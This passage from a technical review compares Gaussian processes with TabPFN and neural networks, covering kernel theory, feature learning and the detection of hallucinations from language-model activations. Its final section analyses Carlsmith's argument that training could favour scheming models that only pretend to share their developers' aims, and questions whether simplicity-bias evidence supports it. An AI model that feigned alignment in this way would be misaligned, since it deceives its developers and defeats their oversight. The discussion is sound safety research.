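| Griewank (20) | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.374 | 0.212 | 0.003 |
| Zakharov (20) | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.149 | 0.122 | 0.239 |
| Ackley (40) | 0.258 | 0.244 | 0.383 | 0.291 | 1.000 |
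| Dixon-Price (40) | 0.382 | 0.106 | 0.402 | 0.310 | 1.000 |
| Rosenbrock (80) | 0.450 | 0.189 | 0.516 | 0.336 | 1.000 |

Johnson and colleagues conclude that GP+, with either kernel, and TabPFN 2.5 perform about equally well on regression. GP+ with the Gaussian kernel had a lower median error than TabPFN 2.5 in 26 of the 36 combinations of problem, size and noise, though several of the differences are tiny. The problems are mathematical formulas with added Gaussian noise, and most of them are smooth, which suits GPs. TabPFN's clearest win was on the Zakharov function, whose outputs span a huge range that the GP programs' default scaling handles badly.

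TabPFN needs no training, but the GP predicts faster once trained. On Rosenbrock with 1,600 examples, GP+ took about two minutes to train on a CPU with the Gaussian kernel and about 36 minutes with the power-exponential kernel. The Gaussian version then made 5,000 predictions in 1.6 seconds, while TabPFN 2.5 took 18 seconds on a GPU.

The optimisation tests started with five examples per input and added up to 30 more, chosen by expected improvement. GP+ did better than TabPFN on every problem except Zakharov. However, GP+ searched for each new experiment by gradient ascent on expected improvement from 64 starting points, while TabPFN scored 5,000 preset candidates and took the best. In 40 or 80 dimensions, 5,000 points cover very little of the space, so some of GP+'s advantage may come from the search rather than better predictions.

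In classification, by contrast, TabPFN was slightly more accurate on average across four datasets with 5 to 300 training examples. GPs overtook it on one, a two-class problem about electricity grid stability, once they had 200 examples. TabPFN 2.5 stayed ahead on the other three, which have categorical inputs or more than two classes, but its lead shrank as the training sets grew. The GPs treated classification as regression on transformed labels, which may have reduced their accuracy.

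Johnson and colleagues did not test two later foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5, which Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) list in *TabPFN*. Pretrained models improved quickly on TabArena, so the tie on regression may already be out of date.

### How likelihood fitting goes wrong

In the table, default GPyTorch scores 1.000 on all three problems with 40 or more inputs, so it learned only the average. GP+ used the same likelihood but did far better because the two programs search for the maximum differently.

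The marginal likelihood often has several local maxima. At a common bad one, the noise variance is large and the GP treats real variation in the targets as noise. The marginal likelihood also has flat regions where gradient ascent makes no progress. GPyTorch starts from a length scale of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the d inputs all lie between 0 and 1, the squared distance between two uniformly random points averages d/6. At that distance, a Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 0.69 has a value of 0.18 for 10 inputs, 0.001 for 40 and about 10⁻⁷⁵ for 1,000. With 1,000 inputs, the kernel matrix is practically the identity and stays so if the length scale changes slightly, so the gradient is zero to within rounding error.

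Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi demonstrated this in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) with a Matérn kernel and 1,000 inputs. After 500 steps of maximising the likelihood, the length scale was still at its starting value. The same problem probably caused GPyTorch's 1.000 scores.

Even a perfect optimiser cannot always determine a separate length scale for each input, because the likelihood depends on the length scales only through the distances between pairs of training points. Ten points have 45 pairwise distances. Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026), in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, point out that with more than 45 inputs, some changes to the length scales leave the likelihood the same but still alter the predictions at new points. They found that a single shared length scale often gave better optimisation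 results, even on functions whose true length scales differed between inputs. Separate length scales did better when the differences were very large.

Johnson and colleagues recommend some simple remedies. GP+ tunes the logarithms of the kernel settings, keeps them within fixed bounds, and runs the optimiser from 16 different starting points. With the power-exponential kernel on the Rosenbrock function, some of the ten runs still ended at bad maxima. The median error was low, at 0.189, but these runs raised the standard deviation to 0.64.

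They also tried replacing the likelihood with a leave-one-out score, which measures how well the GP predicts each training point from all the others. Using this score gave the lowest error on Ackley with 20 examples per input. On Rosenbrock its median error was 2.5, much worse than predicting the average, and on small training sets it usually produced the most overconfident error bars.

The likelihood is more useful for choosing between kernels. On the regression problems, the GP with the highest training likelihood had the lowest test error or came very close to it, but this held for only one of the four classification datasets. On a seven-class dataset of steel plate faults, the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 had the lowest training likelihood of the three kernels but the highest accuracy, by a small margin.

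### Optimisation with hundreds or thousands of inputs

Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, showed that length scales largely caused the poor performance of Bayesian optimisation with an ordinary GP above about 20 inputs, long thought to be its limit. With 24 inputs and a length scale fixed at 0.5, they could not distinguish the kernel matrix from the identity matrix, even with 5,000 evenly spread points. The GP is then informative only very near the points already tested, and they proved that expected improvement in this case picks new points close to the best one so far.

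Distances grow as √d, so they use a prior that makes the length scales grow at the same rate. The prior peaks at about 0.2√d, which is 0.5 for 6 inputs and 16 for 6,392. The kernel value between two typical points is then about 0.14 for any number of inputs. This scaling assumes that each input has only a modest effect. They also fixed the kernel's overall scale, because refitting it during the search tended to drive it towards zero.

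They tested the method on five tasks, ranging from car design with 124 inputs to control of a simulated humanoid robot with 6,392. Compared with methods designed specifically for high-dimensional problems, it ranked first on three tasks and in the top two on the others.

Later papers agree that ordinary GPs work on these tasks but disagree about why. Papenmeier and colleagues found that starting the optimiser from longer length scales was enough, without any prior. They also argue that with around 1,000 inputs, the method succeeds because it searches locally, not because the GP fits the function well. Hvarfner and colleagues' program does encourage local search, since half of its candidate experiments are small changes to the best ones so far.

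In *BO-Arena*, Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026) switched off these altered candidates in November 2026, and the results did not change. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because expected improvement can favour nearby points on its own. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) takes the preference for smooth functions to its extreme by using a modified linear kernel. Doumont and colleagues include this method among the six they consider state of the art. If a linear model does well on a benchmark, a GP's good results on the same benchmark are weak evidence that it has learned a complicated function.

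BO-Arena runs all six methods on problems with 60 to 6,392 inputs, mostly for 1,000 experiments each and with 20 repeats. One of the six is a GP with the NNGP kernel. Hvarfner and colleagues' method, which uses an ordinary Gaussian kernel, did at least as well as this GP on every problem and sometimes considerably better. But the choice of problems matters, because a different method won by a wide margin on each of three artificial functions from other papers.

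Doumont and colleagues find "no compelling evidence" that more complex surrogates, such as finite Bayesian networks or pretrained transformers, beat a well-implemented GP. Earlier papers that favoured such surrogates either left out Hvarfner and colleagues' method or used their own version, which differed from the original. But BO-Arena doesn't test finite networks or pretrained transformers, so whether they are better is still open.

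A large number of experiments is less of an obstacle than it used to be. On problems with about 20,000 evaluations, Doumont and colleagues fitted the GP to only the latest 100 results. Their approach was competitive with a method that uses inducing points to approximate a GP on all the data, and it often reached similar results in far fewer rounds.

### Pretrained surrogates

*α-PFN* (2026) uses a pretrained transformer to speed up entropy search, a family of acquisition functions that choose the experiment expected to give the most information about the function's maximum. This expected information has no simple formula for a GP, so existing programs estimate it by drawing many random functions from the GP, finding the maximum of each and averaging the results. The transformer, trained on 100 million datasets drawn from GPs with one to six inputs, estimates it in one pass for each candidate.

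The transformer was between 1.6 and 72 times as fast as the usual approximations. The comparison somewhat favours the transformer, because the GPs averaged over many kernel settings with a slow sampling method instead of tuning one. The transformer often found equally good solutions on test functions and when tuning machine-learning models, but did worse on some functions unlike its training data. Because the network imitates a GP, its results show that pretraining saves time, but not that networks have a better prior for optimisation.

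### Molecules and proteins

Chemists often describe a molecule by a fingerprint, a list of yes-or-no features such as whether it contains a certain ring. A common kernel for fingerprints is the Tanimoto similarity, the number of features two molecules share divided by the number that at least one of them has. If one molecule has 40 features, another has 50 and they share 30, their similarity is 30/60 = 0.5. A GP with this kernel has very few settings to tune, which suits small datasets.

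Adlam and colleagues tested neural kernels on much larger molecular datasets. The first concerns adeno-associated virus (AAV), which gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells. The task is to predict how well the virus's shell protein works after changes to a stretch of 28 amino acids. The benchmark splits the data in six ways, most of which test predictions for proteins unlike the training examples. The scores are rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

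| Training data | Test data | Kernel | Best reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mutants | Designed proteins | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Designed proteins | Random mutants | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Up to 1 mutation | More mutations | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Up to 2 mutations | More mutations | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Up to 7 mutations | More mutations | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Poorly working proteins | Well-working proteins | 0.34 | 0.39 |

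The kernel, which corresponds to an infinitely wide convolutional network that reads the protein as a sequence, beat the best reported score on three of the six splits. Its largest gain came when the training proteins had at most one mutation. The competing scores come from a 2021 benchmark, so the comparison doesn't include newer models pretrained on large collections of proteins.

The second dataset, ogbg-molpcba, contains about 350,000 training molecules, represented as graphs and labelled with the results of many biological tests. Adlam and colleagues' graph kernel reached an average precision of 0.2651. It beat two plain graph networks with comparable architectures, which scored 0.2020 and 0.2266, but not the best network on the leaderboard in January 2023, which scored 0.3012. The kernel was at a disadvantage because Adlam and colleagues tuned its settings on only 2,500 training examples.

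### Forces between atoms

To simulate how atoms move, a program needs the force on every atom at every step. Quantum-mechanical calculations provide accurate forces but take a lot of computation, so researchers fit a faster model, an interatomic potential, to a limited number of them. GPs are a natural choice because the derivative of a GP is also a GP. If the energy has kernel k(x, x′), where x lists the atoms' coordinates, the covariance between two components of the force is

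cov(Fᵢ(x), Fⱼ(x′)) = ∂²k/∂xᵢ∂x′ⱼ.

The GP can therefore train on forces directly, and its predicted forces always come from a single energy function, so errors in the fit don't make a simulation gain or lose energy. Gaussian approximation potentials, which Albert Bartók and colleagues introduced in 2010, build in more physics by adding up the energies of individual atoms and comparing the atoms' surroundings using a kernel that is unaffected by rotation.

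Even a small study can produce a large linear system. Aspirin has 21 atoms, each with three force components, so 1,000 arrangements of its atoms give 63,000 training targets.

Equivariant networks build in the same symmetries. When the molecule rotates, their internal features rotate with it, and training can still adapt those features to the data. Ilyes Batatia and colleagues reported in 2022 that, with about 1,000 training arrangements of aspirin, the average force error was about 45 meV/Å for Gaussian approximation potentials, 21 for FCHL, a more accurate kernel method, 8 for the equivariant network NequIP, and 7 for their own network, MACE. With an equally good prior, the networks were more accurate than the kernel methods even with few training examples. GPs remain useful for choosing automatically, during a simulation, which arrangements need a new quantum calculation, because their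 error bars give a direct criterion.

### Spatial data

Maps of temperature, rainfall or ore have two or three inputs, so GPs avoid most of the difficulties of high dimensions. The main problem is that one length scale rarely suits a whole map. Elevation, for example, changes much faster in the Rocky Mountains than on the Great Plains. Noack and colleagues address this with kernels that vary from place to place.

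On the US elevation data, two of these kernels had almost the same prediction error but differed more on a score that measures the whole predicted distribution, including its error bars. The score is in the same units as the targets, and lower is better. The kernel with varying length scales scored 63.8, the one with links between distant regions 74.6, the nearest-neighbour approximation 78.4 and inducing points 148.0. These results support using a flexible kernel within GPs, but they don't support using GPs instead of neural networks, because the comparison didn't include a network.

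### Error bars when the kernel is wrong

The elevation scores suggest that a poor choice of kernel may harm the error bars more than the predictions. The two-point example allows an exact calculation. Suppose the true function is a random draw from a GP with the Laplace kernel, but the user assumes a Gaussian kernel. Both kernels have ℓ = 1, and the noise variance is 0.1. At x = 0.5, the user's prediction has a typical error of 0.73, hardly worse than the 0.71 with the correct kernel. But the GP's standard deviation is only 0.30, and its 95% interval contains the true value just 57% of the time. The intervals are too wide if the user makes the opposite mistake and assumes the Laplace kernel when the true function comes from a GP with the Gaussian kernel. The GP's standard deviation is then 0.71, while the typical error is 0.35.

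Johnson and colleagues scored each 95% interval as its width plus 40 times any distance by which the target fell outside it. If prediction errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, intervals of the right width score 4.7σ on average. A model that ignores the inputs and always predicts the average target, with intervals of the right width, therefore scores about 4.7 in units of the targets' standard deviation. The table gives median results with low noise.

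| Problem | Examples | GP+ error | GP+ interval score | TabPFN 2.5 error | TabPFN 2.5 interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckling | 20 | 0.34 | 6.9 | 0.39 | 1.4 |
| Buckling | 80 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| Griewank | 100 | 0.85 | 6.1 | 0.87 | 4.2 |
| Griewank | 400 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 1.1 |
| Zakharov | 100 | 0.60 | 4.4 | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| Zakharov | 400 | 0.24 | 1.3 | 0.12 | 0.2 |

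Trained on 20 examples of Buckling, GP+ predicted far better than always guessing the average, but its intervals scored worse than intervals that ignored the inputs. If the errors were Gaussian and of the same size, correct intervals would score about 1.6. With four times as many examples, the problem disappeared on Buckling and Griewank, but on Zakharov the GP's intervals still scored more than five times as badly as TabPFN's. The scale of the targets caused part of the problem on Buckling, and taking their logarithm before fitting improved both the predictions and the intervals.

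GP error bars are therefore least reliable on very small datasets, where people most want to use them. Before using them as a safety margin, it is worth checking on held-out data how often the intervals contain the true value. Bayesian optimisation is less sensitive to poor error bars, because each new experiment replaces a prediction with a measurement. In Johnson and colleagues' optimisation runs on Buckling, which started from the same 20 examples, the GP still approached the optimum faster than TabPFN.

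## What the comparison shows about the inductive biases of networks

A neural network's inductive bias comes partly from its architecture and random starting weights, which favour some functions over others before training begins. Training adds further bias, mainly by changing the features. A kernel computed at initialisation has only the initial bias, so comparing it with the trained network gives an idea of how much training contributes.

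Earlier results show that architecture and training both matter. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional kernel with pooling was far more accurate than any fully connected network, so much of convolutional networks' advantage on images comes from their architecture and is present before training. But trained networks with pooling were more accurate than their corresponding kernels, and networks provably need far fewer examples than any fixed kernel to learn staircase functions.

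### Kernels taken from a network during training

Researchers can compute a network's tangent kernel at any point in training, using its current weights. If training has improved the features, a later kernel should predict better than the initial one.

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs. At various epochs they replaced the network with its linear approximation around the current weights and trained only that from then on, which amounts to freezing the tangent kernel. Freezing it after three or four epochs cut the error to a third or less of what the initial kernel gave. Freezing it after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as training the full network to the end, so the features did not need to change further for more than half of the training run.

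However, this test doesn't isolate the kernel, because the linear approximation starts from the trained network's predictions. *Properties of the After Kernel* (Long, 2021) avoids this problem by training a new support vector machine from scratch with each extracted kernel. The tasks were to tell 3s from 8s and 5s from 6s in MNIST, and cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. For fully connected networks on digits and a small convolutional network on cats and dogs, the kernel after training was much more accurate than the initial one, and most of the improvement came within a few epochs. For the convolutional network on digits, the initial kernel was already good and training improved it little.

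For much of training, the support vector machine was also more accurate than the network that supplied its kernel, though the network eventually caught up. The network had learned useful features well before its own predictions fully used them.

Long also found that training usually increased the similarity the kernel assigned to an image and a slightly shifted, rotated or enlarged copy of it. Adding shifted and rotated images to the training set improved accuracy but, surprisingly, tended not to increase this invariance. A larger learning rate increased the invariance and produced more accurate kernels, even though all the networks in that comparison were trained to the same loss. Better features may therefore explain why large learning rates sometimes raised accuracy in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

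Researchers disagree somewhat about when this feature learning happens. Fort and colleagues describe a short chaotic phase at the start of training. They copied a partly trained network and trained the copies on different random batches. Copies made after the first two or three epochs ended up in the same region of low error, and the error never rose much along the straight line between their weights. Copies made earlier ended up in different regions. The tangent kernel changed fastest during the same few epochs, then kept changing at a slow, constant rate.

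Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, dispute that the improvement slows down. They plotted the extracted kernel's test error against training time on log-log axes. The error was almost flat for the first half epoch, then fell along a straight line until the network had fitted over 95% of the training set. On ordinary axes, such a line looks like a fast start followed by a slow finish. If the error falls as t^(−1/2), for example, it halves between epochs 1 and 4, but starting from epoch 50 it takes until epoch 200 to halve. Vyas and colleagues accept the earlier measurements and dispute only the interpretation that they show a change of phase. They are probably right about the kernel's accuracy, but the experiment with copied networks is harder to explain by the choice of axes.

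### Networks against their own tangent kernels as data grow

The ranking of two methods at one training-set size can reverse at another, so Vyas and colleagues measured how quickly the error falls as data are added. They trained a Myrtle convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, and compared it with its tangent kernel at the random starting weights and with the infinite-width tangent kernel. All three used the same weight scaling and optimiser, so they would be identical at infinite width.

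The test error fell roughly as n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples.

| Model | Exponent β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Infinite-width tangent kernel | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Tangent kernel at the starting weights | 0.185 | 42 times |

(These exponents are for the share of images misclassified on a two-class task, so they are not comparable with Adlam and colleagues' exponents for squared error.)

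The network kept its advantage when its width, learning rate and batch size were changed. Its exponent was 0.276 with 16 channels and 0.279 with 1,024. Tripling the learning rate gave 0.333, and dividing it by ten gave 0.262. Using the whole training set for every step, instead of small random batches, gave 0.294, so batch noise explains little of the network's advantage.

With the training set fixed at 4,000 images, widening the network first lowered the error and then raised it again, towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The rise was larger on a house-number task with only 1,000 training images, where much wider networks were practical to train. Under this weight scaling, a wider network changes its features less, and eventually the harm from this outweighs the benefit of the extra width.

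No kernel built from a trained network's frozen features reproduces the network's learning curve, because the features keep improving as the network trains on more data. Vyas and colleagues tested kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images. The second kernel was more accurate than the first, but their exponents were only 0.103 and 0.097. In another test, they extracted kernels from networks trained on between 500 and about a million images, and fitted each kernel to just 500 images. The error kept falling as the network's training set grew.

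Vyas and colleagues mainly test two-class tasks on small images, and they claim only that such cases exist. In the earlier CIFAR-10 result, a tangent kernel also fell behind its network as the training set grew, which suggests that their finding is not isolated.

### When feature learning improves the exponent

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, give a condition under which learning features should change the exponent rather than just lower the error by a constant factor. They start from the eigenfunctions of the initial tangent kernel. The k-th eigenvalue is proportional to k^(−α), and the part of the target beyond the k-th eigenfunction has a mean square proportional to k^(−αβ). A small β means that much of the target lies in eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues, which makes the task hard for the kernel. (This β describes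 the task and is not the exponent in the table.)

After t steps with a fixed kernel, gradient descent has learned the eigenfunctions whose eigenvalues λₖ are above about 1/t. These are roughly the first t^(1/α) eigenfunctions, so the remaining loss is proportional to t^(−β).

In their model, feature learning also makes the kernel itself grow. If the loss falls as t^(−χ), the kernel grows as t^(1−χ), and the model has learned every eigenfunction with λₖt^(2−χ) above about 1. The remaining loss is then proportional to t^(−β(2−χ)). Both expressions for the loss must agree, so χ = β(2 − χ), which gives

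χ = 2β/(1 + β).

This is larger than β when β is below 1. When β is above 1, the kernel stops growing and the exponent stays at β.

| Task difficulty β | Exponent, fixed kernel | Exponent, learned features | Extra steps to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 16 times against 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 4 times against 2.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.6 times for both |

Above the boundary at β = 1, the target has a finite norm in the initial kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, so the penalty for fitting it is finite. Below the boundary, no weights of finite norm on the initial features reproduce the target exactly, and the weights keep growing as training goes on. Bordelon and colleagues cite evidence that real datasets usually fall below the boundary.

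The theory held up well in simple cases. For four-layer networks trained on periodic functions, with β set by how fast the high frequencies faded, the loss fell at the predicted rates. The prediction also held for a convolutional network trained on a million synthetic MNIST digits. On CIFAR-5m, the loss followed the prediction at first but later fell faster. This may be because features in the model can only be combinations of the initial ones, while a deep network may not be limited in this way.

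These exponents describe how squared loss changes with the number of training steps when each step uses new examples. The dog and horse experiment trained repeatedly on fixed sets of images, so the theory supports the direction of that result but does not predict its numbers.

A further prediction is that if one architecture's kernel has a larger β than another's, that architecture should also perform better once both learn features. The matched image results agree with this. Architectures with pooling beat those with flattening, which in turn beat fully connected ones, both as kernels and as tuned networks. If the rule holds more widely, engineers could use kernels to choose between architectures, although Bordelon and colleagues say it needs much more testing.

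### The case for the prior at initialisation

Some researchers think that the first source of bias explains most of generalisation. They start from the fact that a large network can fit randomly labelled images perfectly, so limited capacity can't explain why it generalises when the labels are real. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) proposed that random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. Training would then find simple functions because so many settings of the weights produce them.

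Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this by comparing two probabilities for each function. One is the probability that SGD ends at that function. The other is the probability that a network with random weights computes it, given that the network fits the training set. Their method was as follows:

1. Take a two-class task with, typically, 10,000 training images and 100 test images. Count two networks as the same function if they give the same labels to all 100 test images.
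2. Train between 10,000 and a million networks from different starting weights. Stop each one when it classifies every training image correctly, and count how often each function appears.
3. Estimate the second probability from the NNGP posterior, because almost no randomly drawn network would fit 10,000 labels by chance.

Of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions, 913 appeared in both the SGD and NNGP samples for a fully connected network that separated even digits from odd ones. These made up 97.7% of the SGD results and 99.96% of the NNGP results. In both cases, a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the NNGP.

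The two probabilities also agreed well for other optimisers and for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and reasonably well for a recurrent network on film reviews. The NNGP posterior strongly favoured functions with few test errors. It also favoured simple functions, meaning those that put few test inputs close to their decision boundary. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the prior is the main reason networks generalise, and that the optimiser and its settings have only a second-order effect.

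The agreement is real, but part of it is less surprising than the huge number of possible functions makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images are nearly independent, so a function's probability is approximately a product of 100 factors, one for each image. Since both methods classify more than 98% of the digits correctly, most of those factors are close to 1. If their predictions are uncertain for the same few digits, the two methods will automatically agree about which functions are likely.

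### Objections from feature learning

The NNGP is a fixed kernel, so it can reproduce the results of SGD only where learned features make little difference. Telling even digits from odd ones is such a task. On CIFAR-10, trained pooling networks clearly outperformed the NNGP kernel, and the exponents for dogs and horses imply that such differences grow with the training set.

Training settings can also change the result a great deal while the prior stays the same. Weight decay and early stopping together added 15 points to the accuracy of one of Lee and colleagues' flattening networks, which seems too much to call a second-order effect. One could treat weight decay as a different prior over the weights, but that prior is not the distribution from which the starting weights were drawn.

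A third difficulty is that, in Mingard and colleagues' own comparison on the digit task, the NTK matched SGD less well than the account that leaves training out, even though the NTK includes training. The functions that the NTK found made up only 65.8% of SGD's results. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the NTK's infinitely small learning rate is the cause, which would mean that step size affects the bias.

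These results are compatible with the idea that SGD roughly samples from a Bayesian posterior, because a finite network's posterior need not correspond to a fixed kernel. In Barbier and colleagues' work, optimal Bayesian networks learned features, although training algorithms did not always reach the solutions with high posterior probability. The 2018 paper also mentions possible evidence that SGD sometimes departs from Bayesian sampling.

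Infinitely wide networks can also learn features, depending on how their weights and learning rates are scaled. Greg Yang and Edward Hu proved in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) that, for a natural family of scalings, every stable and nontrivial infinite-width limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. Standard scaling and NTK scaling give fixed kernels. Yang and Hu's scaling, μP, gives feature learning, and its infinite-width limit outperformed the NNGP and NTK limits, as well as finite networks, at learning word vectors and at recognising handwritten characters from a few examples. Results about the NNGP therefore may not hold for infinitely wide networks that learn features.

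Lauditi and colleagues' adaptive kernels don't contradict this, because they depend on the training data. In an experiment with 300 CIFAR-10 images and a network 5,000 units wide, kernel regression with the final kernel matched the network's predictions only when the network was trained with weight decay.

Both camps agree that the randomness of SGD's batches seems to matter little. Mingard and colleagues tested whether some special property of SGD makes networks generalise, and found little sign of one. The dog and horse network kept its advantage without batch noise, and in Bordelon and colleagues' theory this noise does not affect the exponents on hard tasks. The benefit of training seems to come mostly from gradient descent moving the features.

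### Fine-tuning as kernel regression

A network that has already learned good features may need no new ones for a related task. Its tangent kernel at the pretrained weights should then describe further training well. Alexander Wei and colleagues found that regression with such a kernel came within 6 percentage points of fine-tuning on several image tasks. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) cite this result in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* and ask whether the same holds for language models, which people often fine-tune on a few dozen examples without the overfitting one might expect from 100 million weights.

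"A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" studies models pretrained to fill in missing words. To fine-tune such a model to judge whether a review is favourable, for instance, it is common either to add a new classifier on top or to add a prompt such as "It was [blank]" and compare the scores for "great" and "terrible". On 14 language tasks, the kernel did well only with a suitable prompt. Where it did well, it often also described the course of fine-tuning.

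Malladi and colleagues attribute this to how little the prompted model has to change. If it already gives the right word a probability of 0.95, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that word's score is −0.05. For a new two-class classifier that gives each class a probability of 0.5, the derivative is −0.5, so its first updates are ten times larger if the gradients of the score are the same. Small updates keep training in the lazy regime. Their proof assumes that an infinitely wide pretrained model with the right prompt would solve the task without any fine-tuning.

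The usual optimiser for language models, Adam, needs a different kernel because it rescales each weight's update. Early in training it behaves roughly like a method that uses only the sign of each derivative. The change in the prediction at x after a step on x′ is then proportional to

∇f(x)·sign(∇f(x′)).

This is not strictly a kernel, because swapping x and x′ changes its value, so Malladi and colleagues also tried a symmetric version that takes signs on both sides. The approximation covers only the early part of training, and they cite a proof that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

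Lazy fine-tuning is therefore compatible with the evidence that networks depend on feature learning, because pretraining shaped the kernel that stays fixed during fine-tuning. The experiments with frozen kernels on dogs and horses suggest that the fixed-kernel description would become less accurate as the fine-tuning set grows, because a network that can change its features would outperform the frozen kernel.

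### Detecting concepts in a language model's activations

Kernel methods can also work directly on a language model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for a piece of text. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, used RFMs to detect whether text contains false statements, toxic language or harmful requests. They proceeded in three stages:

1. For each layer, train an RFM with a Laplace kernel to predict the label from the activations at the last token (word or word fragment).
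2. Project the activations onto the top eigenvectors of its AGOP.
3. Combine the projections from all layers and train a final predictor on them.

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of detecting hallucinations, or made-up content, from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. For HaluEval-Wild, the task is instead to sort user questions that tend to cause hallucinations into six types. The last column gives the accuracy when the researchers simply asked the same model for the answer.

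| Benchmark | RFM in both stages | Linear regression in both stages | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions and answers | 93.8 | 92.9 | 60.0 |
| HaluEval, general | 83.7 | 84.0 | 76.8 |
| FAVA | 68.4 | 66.1 | 54.3 |
| HaluEval-Wild | 64.5 | 63.7 | 39.9 |

The model's activations contain much more information than its answers show. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, reached only 65.2% on the first benchmark when asked to judge the same text. But the kernel adds little, since linear regression is within about two points of the RFM on every benchmark, and on the last two the difference is well within the margin of error.

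RFMs helped more when the detector could use only one layer than when it combined all layers. On AgentHarm, a test of harmful requests, the best single layer of the larger Llama-3.3-70B gave an F1 score of 0.850 with an RFM and 0.669 with linear regression. (F1 combines the share of harmful cases a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) With all layers combined, linear regression scored 0.825. On toxic chat messages, the linear detector slightly outperformed the RFM for this model.

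Linear detectors do well on the activations, so pretraining has evidently arranged many concepts along a few directions rather than tangling them together. A simple predictor can therefore detect a concept from few labels, and Beaglehole and colleagues report using as few as 64 labelled prompts.

A direction can influence a model without being a good detector of concepts. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compared directions from RFMs with directions that fine-tuning methods had learned to change a model's behaviour. For each of 11 tasks, it tested how well the concept in a prompt could be predicted from the prompt's projection onto a single direction in each layer. The RFM directions were reliable detectors, but those from the fine-tuning method ReFT were not, even though interpretability research had inspired ReFT.

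A successful detector shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it when writing an answer. The test examples also come from the same benchmarks as the labelled training data, except in the general HaluEval test, which reuses directions learned from questions and answers. Accuracy on that test was about ten points lower, although the task itself may be harder.

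### Arguments about which goals training favours

The bias towards simple functions matters to a debate in AI safety about what goals an advanced AI system would acquire in training. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines the argument that training could favour a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Many goals would give a model a reason to behave well during training, and some may be simpler than the goal its developers intended, so a bias towards simplicity might lead to one of these instead. Carlsmith doubts that the advantage in simplicity would be large.

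Mingard and colleagues' experiments support the general premise that networks are biased toward simple functions, but they can't support the rest of the argument. Mingard and colleagues define a function by its labels on 50 or 100 test examples that resemble the training data. Two systems with different goals would count as the same function if they differed only in situations that the test set leaves out. The researchers measure simplicity by how few inputs lie near a decision boundary, and that measure has no obvious counterpart for goals.

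The experiments also compare small networks on two-class tasks with a kernel that can't learn features. Evidence from extracted kernels suggests that a network's inductive bias shifts considerably over a training run much shorter than a large language model's pretraining. By the time developers fine-tune a language model towards particular behaviour, what it learns easily depends on pretrained features that the prior at initialisation doesn't describe. The same limitation applies to reassuring arguments that networks generalise well because simple functions are the ones people want.

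Malladi and colleagues compute their kernel at the pretrained weights, which makes it more relevant to fine-tuning. In principle, its eigenvalues could be used to predict which of two behaviours a short fine-tuning run would learn from fewer examples. However, their experiments used classification tasks with known right answers, and extending the results to the goals of a system that acts over many steps would require a different kind of evidence.
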